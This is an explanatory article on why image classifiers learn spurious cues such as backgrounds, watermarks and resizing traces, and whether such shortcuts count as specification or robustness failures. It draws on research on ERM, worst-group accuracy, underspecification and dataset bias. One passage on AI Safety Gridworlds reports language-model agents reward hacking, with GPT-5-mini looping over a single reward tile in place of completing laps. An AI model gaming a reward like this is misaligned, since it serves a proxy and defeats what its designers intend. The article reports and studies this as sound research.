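# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: specification failures or robustness failures

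## How image classifiers are trained, and what specification and robustness mean

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". Engineers train the program rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect pictures that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those labels. The program can match the labels very well for a reason the engineers never intended. If nearly every picture of a dumbbell in the collection also shows an arm, a program that responds partly to arms will score well on dumbbells.

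Google engineers Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe what looks like such a case in *Inceptionism*. To check which features a neural network had learned, they started with an image of random noise and altered it step by step to raise the network's score for a chosen label, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. For "dumbbell", this produced recognisable dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the training pictures had never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

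The pictures suggest that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell", but they do not establish that the network would mislabel a dumbbell lying on a gym floor. The engineers reported no test of this.

Suppose an image classifier fails to recognise a dumbbell when no arm is holding it. This can be described as a specification failure, because the engineers wanted a classifier that recognises dumbbells but set an objective that rewarded recognising dumbbells with arms. It can also be described as a robustness failure, because the engineers correctly asked for accurate labels but the trained classifier breaks on unusual pictures. The choice matters because engineers would re-examine the data and the objective under the first description, and the network and its conditions of use under the second. The same choice arises for a cow on a beach, an X-ray that carries a hospital's mark, and a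 printed patch placed in a scene to mislead a camera.

### What training minimises

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. The classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written as $\theta$, and for each image it outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function $\ell(\theta; (x, y))$ turns that output into a single number, which is low when the output is good. According to Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), most methods use a loss called cross-entropy, which behaves much like a count of errors but suits the optimisation routines better. For one image, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5,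 and about 4.6 when the classifier is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01.

The training objective is the average of this loss over the $n$ labelled images in the training set:

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk, and choosing $\theta$ to make it small is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Training repeatedly takes a small batch of images, works out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, and makes that change.

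An image classifier is meant to work on images beyond its training set. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard goal as a low *expected* loss, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(\theta; (x,y))]$, where $P$ is the distribution that the training images came from. The average loss over the training images stands in for this expectation, a substitution that is well understood and usually works. The problem with the dumbbells is that $P$ itself may contain hardly any without arms.

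The only data in the formula are images and labels. The label "dumbbell" applies to the whole picture and doesn't indicate which pixels show the dumbbell and which show the person. Mordvintsev and his co-authors gave the example of a fork, which needs a handle and two to four tines but can be any size, colour or orientation. Engineers hope the classifier will learn these criteria from examples, but none of them appear in $\hat{L}$, and the classifier can lower $\hat{L}$ by using any property of a picture that correlates with the label.

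### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Before training, engineers normally set aside a random part of the collection as a test set. This helps detect memorisation. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training images, but if it had done only that, it would do badly on images it had never processed. However, a random split gives the test set the same peculiarities as the training set, so if dumbbells appear with arms in the training images, they also do in the test images.

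In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to rely on position alone. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

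More test images from the same source would not have helped. If two rules give different answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images drawn from $P$, their accuracies on $P$ can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For shape and position in the toy data, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so both rules would get the same score on a test set of any size. For real photographs, $\varepsilon$ is rarely zero, but it may be a fraction of a per cent, and a good classifier's ordinary errors can easily hide a difference that small.

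A *shortcut* is a decision rule that does well on the training data and on test data from the same distribution, but relies on a property the designers did not want it to use. The ordinary test exposes memorisation, but exposing a shortcut requires testing on pictures from a different distribution, in which the unwanted property and the label no longer occur together.

Shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets is routine, but it makes lasting patterns harder to identify than necessary. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different groups of writers under different conditions, and the people who prepared the collection shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. Shuffling makes the two sets comparable, but it also discards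 the record of what changed from one group of writers to the next, which is the best clue to which patterns will last.

The toy experiment has one more detail that bears on the dumbbells. The network that learned positions was a *fully connected* one, in which every unit takes input from every pixel. Geirhos and his co-authors remark that a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut by design. So the same pictures and the same loss can yield a different rule in a different network. The tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well is its *inductive bias*. (Geirhos and colleagues use the term more widely and count the training data as part of it. The narrower sense is more useful for assigning blame, since it keeps what the network contributes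 apart from what the pictures contribute.)

### Core features, spurious features and groups

Recent papers distinguish *core features* from *spurious features*. In *HSFM* (2026), the standard example is a data set of birds photographed against land or water, where the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious feature. Papers agree less on what makes a feature spurious. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) requires that a spurious feature predict the label in the training set but not necessarily in the test set. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes spurious features as predicting the label on average without being causally related to it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

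Whether a feature counts as spurious can depend on whether the definition is based on stability or on what the designers want. Cows do graze on grass, so if a classifier were only ever given photographs from farms, grass would go on predicting cows indefinitely. Grass would not be spurious under a definition based on stability, but a designer who wanted a cow recogniser might still object to the classifier relying on it. The simplest approach is to define the terms by the designers' wishes. A core feature is a property of the image that they want the label to depend on, such as the animal's shape. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the label in the training data but that they do not want the classifier to rely on. This makes the distinction relative to somebody's intentions, which Geirhos and colleagues accept when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

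Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network is trained on pictures where most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts. The network fails on cows at the beach because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The two animals and two backgrounds make four groups of pictures. The table shows, with invented numbers, how that rule performs on 1,000 test pictures.

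| Group | Pictures | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on pasture | 480 | 480 | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Camel on pasture | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 480 | 480 | 100% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 96%, although it has learned nothing about animals. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious feature, which is zero here.

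Worst-group accuracy also limits how far overall accuracy can fall under one common kind of *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the images used in training and those met in use. In this kind of shift, only the proportion of images from each group changes. If a fraction $q_g$ of the new images belongs to group $g$, and the classifier has accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ on that group, its overall accuracy becomes $\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$. With the four groups in equal numbers, the accuracy of the classifier in the table drops from 96% to 50%. Whatever the proportions, overall accuracy cannot fall below the lowest $\mathrm{Acc}_g$, which is the worst-group accuracy. This guarantee does not hold when the images within a group change, as they would with a new camera or a printed patch placed in the scene.

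Real results are less extreme than those in the table but still show a large gap. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds data set by placing cut-out birds on photographs of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy in the test but 60.0% on its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, a network trained the same way reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the *training* images in their worst group, so they had fitted the few exceptions but often failed on new ones like them. A rule based only on the background would score zero on waterbirds over land, so the network that scored 60% must also have used the bird to some extent.

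Measuring worst-group accuracy requires somebody to know which groups to look at, and then to label every test picture with its background or whatever other cue is suspected. Sagawa and colleagues could do this because they had put the backgrounds in themselves. The measure can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. Before Mordvintsev and his colleagues generated their pictures, for example, people had little reason to sort dumbbells by whether an arm was holding them.

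### Two definitions of a specification failure

The terms used so far describe what goes wrong, but not whether it is a failure of specification or of robustness. The literature has two main definitions of that distinction. The more precise one comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, presents a suite of tiny worlds, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten. Every world has a reward function $R$, which the agent observes and which assigns a number to each combination of state and action. It also has a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and measures how well the agent does what the designers want. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if $R$ and $R^*$ differ, and as one of robustness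 if they are identical but the agent still has trouble.

Two environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* show the difference between specification and robustness problems. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can earn as much by stepping back and forth over a single tile. This is a specification problem because $R$ rewards tile entries rather than the laps that $R^*$ measures. In the lava world, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which is moved by one cell in the test. An agent that repeats its learned route will fail, even though the rewards for falling in and for reaching the goal are the same as in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies this as a robustness problem, along with problems that involve adversaries.

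In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) restate the split in the same terms and turn the grids into text for language models. GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop in the boat race. All four models they tested without further training had negative average rewards in the lava world, where roughly 40 points were available.

Rudner and Toner use three levels instead of two functions. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description of the objective that fully matches what the designers want. The *design specification* is what they actually build into the system, normally a proxy. The *revealed specification* is what the system does in the world. For a robot that should carry a mug across a room without breaking anything, the design specification might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness, and the revealed specification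 is what the robot actually does with the mug. A specification problem appears as a mismatch between these levels.

For image classifiers, the brief treats the objective of misclassifying as few training images as possible as a proxy for finding a model that "classifies any image correctly". It also counts image classification among the tasks for which good enough proxies are relatively easy to find. The bird experiment suggests that whether this proxy is good enough depends a good deal on which birds are used to test the classifier.

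Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika announced in September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Assurance roughly means being able to analyse and understand a system. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) also credit Ortega and Maini with identifying the gap between ideal and design specification.

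### The dumbbell under both definitions

On a quick reading of these terms, the dumbbell network fits both categories. The introductory brief in CSET's series describes robustness as continuing to operate safely in unfamiliar settings, and specification as getting behaviour to align with the designer's intentions. A dumbbell without an arm is an unfamiliar setting for the network, and the designer did not intend the network to mislabel it.

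The result of the Gridworlds test on a classifier depends on what is treated as the counterpart of $R$, so the test is less decisive than it looks. In a gridworld, $R$ covers every state and action, including those the agent never met in training. A classifier's objective contains two possible counterparts. One is the loss $\ell$, which can score any labelled picture. For a correctly labelled picture of a dumbbell alone on the floor, $\ell$ is low if the classifier answers "dumbbell" and high if it does not, as the engineers want. If $\ell$ is the counterpart of $R$, then $R$ and $R^*$ agree and the failure is one of robustness. The other is the average loss $\hat{L}$ over the pictures that the engineers collected. If none of them shows a dumbbell alone, $\hat{L}$ is the same whichever answer the classifier gives for such a picture, but the engineers still want the correct one. If $\hat{L}$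 is the counterpart, then $R$ and $R^*$ differ and the same mistake is a failure of specification.

The three levels have a different problem. Every classifier has a gap between its ideal and design specifications, even one that works well, because no finite set of pictures covers every possible image. The gap alone therefore cannot distinguish one kind of failure from another. The design specification also does not fully determine what the system will do. In the stars-and-moons example, several rules were compatible with the pictures and the loss, and the type of network helped determine which one the system learned. One can blame the design for allowing several rules, or the network for the one it learned, and the three levels provide no way to choose between these explanations.

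Authors also disagree about how much the word "specification" covers. Two DeepMind papers that share an author, Tom Everitt, classify distribution shift differently. Leike and colleagues put it under robustness, as does CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which counts a model used outside the setting it was trained for as a robustness matter. Kenton and colleagues list it as a form of misspecification, because the designer may have failed to say what should happen in unfamiliar situations, and they add flawed training data as another form. Between those two papers, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues' *Specification gaming* (2020) had already extended "task specification" to include the choice of training environment. Rudner and Toner confine the term to the objective function. Yet one of their main examples, an Amazon tool that rated job applicants, went wrong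 because it learned from the résumés of people Amazon had hired in the past, when the company wanted strong candidates. The target itself was wrong in that case, whereas a picture of a dumbbell and an arm is correctly labelled "dumbbell".

Some of the uncertainty is factual and would remain even if everyone agreed on what the terms mean. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not count how many training images showed dumbbells without arms. If there were none, the network had no way to learn from the images which part was the dumbbell and which was the arm. If there were a fair number, the images contained the information needed to tell them apart, and the network failed to use it.

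## How the training data and the loss reward an unintended cue

The number of armless dumbbells in the training pictures matters because it helps determine which rule has the lowest loss. We can separate the effect of the pictures and the loss from the effect of the network by imagining a perfect learner, which has unlimited pictures from the same source, can represent any rule, and always finds one with the lowest average loss. If every lowest-loss rule relies on an unintended cue, the network isn't the cause, because a better network would rely on the cue too. If only some of them do, the pictures and the loss permit the shortcut but don't require it.

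### When the background predicts the label better than the shape

In a simplified version of the cows and camels example, half the pictures show cows and half show camels, and the learner gets two cues from each picture. The animal's shape matches the label 90% of the time, because some animals are distant or half hidden. The background (pasture for cows, sand for camels) matches the label 95% of the time. Within each class the two cues are independent, so a picture with a misleading shape is no more likely than any other to have a misleading background.

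Write $y = +1$ for a cow and $y = -1$ for a camel. Let $s$ be $+1$ when the shape looks like a cow's and $-1$ when it looks like a camel's, and let $b$ be $+1$ for pasture and $-1$ for sand. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a cow as a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,b)}{P(y=-1\mid s,b)} = \frac{P(s\mid y=+1)}{P(s\mid y=-1)}\times\frac{P(b\mid y=+1)}{P(b\mid y=-1)}$$

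A cow-like shape makes the first ratio 0.90/0.10 = 9, and a camel-like shape makes it 1/9. Pasture makes the second ratio 0.95/0.05 = 19, and sand makes it 1/19. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,b)}{P(y=-1\mid s,b)} = s\log 9 + b\log 19 \approx 2.20\,s + 2.94\,b$$

A learner that minimises cross-entropy will arrive at these weights, because the average loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true frequencies. If 68 out of 100 pictures with a certain combination of cues show camels, the average loss on those pictures is lowest when the classifier gives "camel" a probability of 0.68. Arjovsky and colleagues use the general form of this result, and *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the weight for a single spurious cue. If the cue matches the label with frequency $\lambda$, the best weight on it is $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, which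 is 2.94 when $\lambda$ is 0.95.

For a cow standing on sand, with its shape clearly visible, the sum is 2.20 − 2.94, or about −0.75. That corresponds to a probability of 0.68 for "camel". Counting 1,000 typical pictures gives the same probability.

| Shape cue | Background cue | Pictures | Answer of the lowest-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | Right |
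| Right | Wrong | 45 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Wrong |

The cues conflict in 140 pictures, and the background indicates the correct label in 95 (68%) of them. The lowest-loss rule therefore always predicts the label associated with the background. The shape affects only the rule's confidence, which is about 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they conflict.

On the training data, a rule based on the background alone is 95% accurate, while a rule based on shape alone is 90% accurate. The average loss is about 0.20 for the background rule, 0.33 for the shape rule, and 0.12 for a rule that weighs both cues. The designers want the shape rule, but its loss is more than two and a half times the lowest possible loss, which the rule using both cues achieves.

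Suppose the classifier is then used where the background is unrelated to the animal. The shape rule is still 90% accurate, but the accuracy of the lowest-loss rule drops to 50%. Its average loss rises to about 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every picture a probability of one half, because it gives high probabilities to many wrong answers.

Collecting more pictures from the same source would not help, because the weights depend only on how often each cue matches the label. A larger collection would only give more precise estimates of the same weights. The background can also outweigh the shape even if no single background cue is more reliable than the shape. If the shape were right 95% of the time and two independent background cues (the ground and the vegetation, say) were each right 90% of the time, the combined weight of the background cues would be 4.39, compared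 with 2.94 for the shape.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) works out a version in which the cues are continuous measurements with Gaussian noise. Where the spurious cue goes with the label in the usual way, the best weight on each cue is proportional to its strength. Where the correlation is reversed, as with cows on sand and camels on pasture, the best weight on the spurious cue has the same size but the opposite sign. No single pair of weights is best for both sets of pictures, and the average loss favours the set with more pictures. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write that average as a sum over groups, which amounts to

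$$L = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of pictures in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss on them. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land had a combined weight of just over 1%.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran a similar test on a real network with Colored MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way on both training sets was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test. A network given the same digits in grey was 73.5% accurate in training and 73.0% in the test. Colour alone would have given 10% in the test, so the first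 network must have used the shape a little.

This experiment depends on its flipped labels, which limits the argument. When annotators label a photograph by looking at it, the animal almost completely determines the label. A learner that recognised every animal would gain nothing from the background. Arjovsky and colleagues make this point in an imagined dialogue between two students, one of whom argues that ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding when the labelling is nearly deterministic and the same everywhere.

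The worked example therefore needs a reason why the network can't reliably predict the label from the animal's shape alone. The animal may be hard to see, or the label may come from outside the picture, as when an X-ray is labeled from a biopsy. The shape may also be clear but the network unable to extract it reliably, in which case the network is part of the cause. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds a related condition in a simplified model, where ordinary training is guaranteed to learn good core features only when they are less noisy than the spurious ones.

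### When both cues are perfect

Change the example so that the shape and the background both match the label in every training picture. If the classifier computes a score $w_s s + w_b b$, the two cues are always equal and the loss on every picture is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w_s + w_b)}\right)$$

The training loss depends only on the sum of the weights. It is about 0.007 for a classifier with all its weight on the shape ($w_s = 5$, $w_b = 0$), for one with all its weight on the background, and for one that splits the weight equally. For a cow on sand, the shape classifier gives "cow" a probability of 99%, the background classifier gives "camel" 99%, and the classifier with equal weights gives each 50%. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the training pictures favours any of these classifiers over the others.

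The order in which a network learns the cues can then determine which one it relies on. According to *Complexity Matters*, once a network has learned a spurious cue, it learns the core cue more slowly, with its speed multiplied by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of images in which the spurious cue matches the label. Learning slows because the images that the spurious cue already gets right leave little error to correct. The factor is 0.19 when the cue matches the label 95% of the time. When the match is perfect, the factor is zero, so training no longer pushes a network that learned the background first to learn the shape.

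*Underspecification* means that many different functions meet the training objective equally well but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to the whole *pipeline*, meaning the data, network, loss and training procedure together. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out pictures from the training source. This can happen even if the cues are imperfect, as long as the classifiers' scores on the ordinary test are too close to tell them apart.

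To test whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets details such as the starting parameters and the order of the pictures. They ran *stress tests* on the copies, using pictures that differ from the training pictures in a chosen way. One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

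The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other pictures. These copies lost less accuracy on altered images, but their results still varied. They averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% when the contrast was greatly reduced, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. In smaller experiments on eye and skin images, networks that differed only in their seed also varied more on images from an unfamiliar camera or of particular skin types than they did overall.

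These results show that the ordinary test score leaves some behaviour undetermined, but differences between seeds account for only part of the problem. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places, the ResNet-50 copies averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of just 0.2 points. Every copy scored about 50 points lower than on the ordinary test, so the seed can't explain the fall. The training pictures may have rewarded the same inadequate rule in every copy, or the copies may have shared an inductive bias towards it. Changing the seed can't distinguish these explanations, because the pictures and the type of network stay the same.

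D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish underspecification from *structural* failures, in which doing well on data from the training source conflicts with doing what the designers want. The example of cows and camels with a 95% background cue is a structural failure in this sense. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, adds that behaviour can still vary between training runs after engineers have dealt with badly collected data and mismatched tasks.

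The variation also makes it harder to compare networks. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that two runs of the same medical imaging model can differ by a statistically significant amount, so a similar difference between two competing models is weak evidence that one design is better.

### How the correlations get into the pictures

Some correlations in the training data also exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a random sample of bird photographs would link the bird to the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls these correlations *world-induced* and separates them from *sampling-induced* ones, which exist only because of the way the data were collected. In its example of the second kind, all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's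 signature and none of the landbird pictures do. Better sampling would remove the signature as a cue, but to remove the water background as well, engineers would have to deliberately make the dataset unrepresentative of the world.

How useful a cue is also depends on the other classes. Grass distinguishes cows from camels but not from sheep. The images labeled "not a cow" can therefore create a shortcut for cows, even if the pictures of cows are varied.

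Each dataset also carries traces of the people and methods that produced it. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 well-known datasets an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". It did far better than chance, which they attributed to differences in the scenes collectors chose, in photographic style and in how objects were framed. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the task with three much larger web datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the correct source 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

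Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tested which cues let a network identify the collection a picture came from. They removed most of the information from each picture and trained a new network on what was left. Accuracy was 82.0% with the full pictures, 73.2% with only the outlines of objects, and 48.5% with only each picture's average colour. A language model given only a machine-written caption of each picture reached between 63.8% and 66.1%. YFCC had darker pictures and more outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp had many digital graphics.

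In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that such scores greatly overstate the differences in content. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. They note that a network with 7,000 parameters had reached 72.4% on the three-way game, while 20 human experts had reached 45.4%. Networks could also play the game with computer-generated patterns that had no meaningful content. When they grouped the real pictures by content, without telling the program which collection each one came from, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance.

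This evidence makes it unsafe to treat the 84.7% accuracy as a measure of how much the subjects of the pictures differ, but it doesn't show that they are the same. Captions can't directly carry traces of resizing, yet captions alone gave twice the accuracy of guessing. Grouping images by content can also miss a real difference between collections if other differences, such as indoor versus outdoor, are larger.

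Traces of resizing are at least as important a source of shortcuts as the subjects of the pictures. If an engineer takes the cows from one website and the camels from another, these traces make the pictures' original size a cue that predicts the label, and nobody looking at the pictures would notice it. Watermarks can also become cues. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the common unintended cues in some ImageNet classes.

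Chance can produce a correlation too, especially in a small collection. With ten pictures and a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no properties, each as random as a coin toss, about one property on average will match the labels perfectly. More pictures from the same source would remove shortcuts of this kind, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that systematic correlations persist in very large collections.

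Labelling and cropping introduce further cues. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes how ImageNet's makers searched the internet for a class name and then asked people whether each picture they found contained that class. If a picture of a desk came from a search for "computer mouse" and contained a mouse, it was labelled only "computer mouse". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead asked annotators to identify every object in the picture and the main one.

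In the most thorough check so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which is normally used for testing. A third of the pictures contained objects from several ImageNet classes. In one picture labelled "computer mouse", they also marked a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and several other objects. The original label usually reflected the search term used to find the picture, and often did not name the most prominent object. Earlier checks found several classes in 11% to 22% of the pictures, so the share depends partly on how carefully the annotators look.

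Training can lower the loss by linking "computer mouse" to desks and keyboards. Cropping can make this worse. Training programs commonly use a random rectangle from each picture but keep the picture's label, so the network sometimes gets an image labelled "computer mouse" that shows only part of a desk.

### Wrong labels and skewed samples

A picture of a mouse on a desk is correctly labeled "computer mouse", but if nearly all the mice in a collection are on desks, the sample is at fault. Wrong labels are a different fault. For example, ImageNet labels a photograph of a suspension bridge "pier". Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the validation labels to be incorrect, and 3.8% of the pictures to contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

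Correcting every label in the collection would fix the mislabeled pictures but not the skewed sample. The bridge would get a new label, but the mice would still be on desks, and training would reward a network just as much for responding to the desks. Fixing the skewed sample requires using different pictures or weighting the existing ones differently.

Wrong labels do not always encourage a shortcut. Suppose the shape identifies the animal perfectly, the background matches the animal 95% of the time, and annotators flip 10% of the labels at random. The shape then matches the label 90% of the time and the background matches it 86% of the time. Once the learner uses the shape, the background doesn't help predict which labels the annotators flipped, so the best weight on the background is zero. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that, as long as fewer than half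 the labels are wrong, the best classifier for the noisy data is at least as accurate as one that uses only the spurious cues.

That result assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a large network can reduce its training loss further by memorising the mislabelled pictures. *Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that these wrong labels and the spurious cues can together prevent the network from learning a rule that works elsewhere. In its experiments, more data gradually eases both problems.

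Label errors that depend on the background are more harmful than random ones, because more data does not average them out. If a search for "cow" returns some empty pastures and the checkers accept them, those pictures are labeled "cow" with no cow in them. The pasture is then the only thing in the picture that predicts the label, so even a perfect learner would give it some weight. An audit that counted only the percentage of wrong labels would miss their correlation with the background, which matters most.

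### What the data and the loss determine

Engineers can partly test whether the data and the loss reward a cue by training a second network without it. In Colored MNIST, removing the colour lowered training accuracy by about 14 percentage points, from 87.4% to 73.5%, so any method that minimised the same loss on the same pictures more effectively would still have used colour. For the shape rule to achieve the lowest loss, the engineers would have to change the pictures, the weight given to each picture, or the loss.

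In the stars and moons example, removing position as a cue would not have lowered the best possible accuracy, so engineers could change the result either by adding pictures in which position and shape conflict or by changing the network. Comparing a network that can use position with one that can't is less clear when the second is only slightly less accurate, because it may be bad at extracting shape.

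Neither example covers the case where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the background predicts it well but not perfectly. A rule that uses the core feature then has the lowest loss, and a perfect learner would ignore the background. Waterbirds is close to this case because the bird's species determines the label in every picture, yet the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained still misclassified 40% of the images in its worst group.

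## Why networks prefer some cues over others

To explain why the Waterbirds network still relied partly on the background, we need to know how training picks one rule among the many that fit the data. This preference for some rules over others is called inductive bias. Much of the evidence about it comes from artificial tasks, because researchers know the best rule for those tasks and can measure how far a network departs from it.

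### Large margins and small weights

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem in a task with no pictures at all. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. With $y$ for the animal and $b$ for the background, each $+1$ or $-1$ as in the earlier example of cows and camels, the list is

$$x = (10b,\; y,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{298})$$

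Each example consists of 300 numbers. The first is the background cue multiplied by 10, and its sign matches the label in about 90% of the training examples. The second is the shape cue, which always equals the label. The other 298 are random noise. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive.

The researchers trained this classifier on 1,000 examples, using cross-entropy and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They tested it on examples in which the background matched the label only 10% of the time. A rule that used only the second number would have classified both sets perfectly. The trained classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. On the test set, it was right about 90% of the time when the background matched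 the label and about 30% when it didn't. The final training loss was around one billionth, so training had not got stuck at a poor solution.

The explanation depends on the *margin*, the classifier's total multiplied by the label. The margin is positive when the answer is correct, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. For a margin $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Once every training example has a positive margin, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further, so many different rules can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, of these rules, gradient descent in a linear classifier approaches the *max-margin* rule, which gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights, measured by the sum of their squares.

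Keeping the weights small favours the background because its values are ten times larger than those for shape. A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. With the background alone, a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin wherever the background matches the label, and the sum is 0.01. Exceptions, such as cows on sand, get a margin of −1.

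The classifier can use the noise to classify the exceptions correctly, because each example's 298 random numbers identify it. Weights aligned with one exception's numbers can raise its margin by 2 with a sum of squares of about 4/298, or 0.013, and they typically shift the margin of any other example by only about 0.12. With a single exception, a rule that combines the background with that exception's memorised noise therefore needs a sum of squares of a few hundredths, compared with 1 for the shape rule.

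Each further exception increases the weights needed to rely on the background. Puli and colleagues prove that the background will very probably contribute more than the shape to the max-margin rule if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of a large enough training set, there are enough noise dimensions for the number of exceptions, and the background feature's values are large enough. The classifier then does worse than chance on new exceptions.

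Waterbirds shows the same pattern, with near-perfect accuracy on the training exceptions and frequent errors on new ones. This classifier had only 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, although researchers often attribute such memorisation to networks having more parameters than examples. The perfect learner described earlier would avoid the problem because it could not memorise the individual details of an unlimited supply of exceptions.

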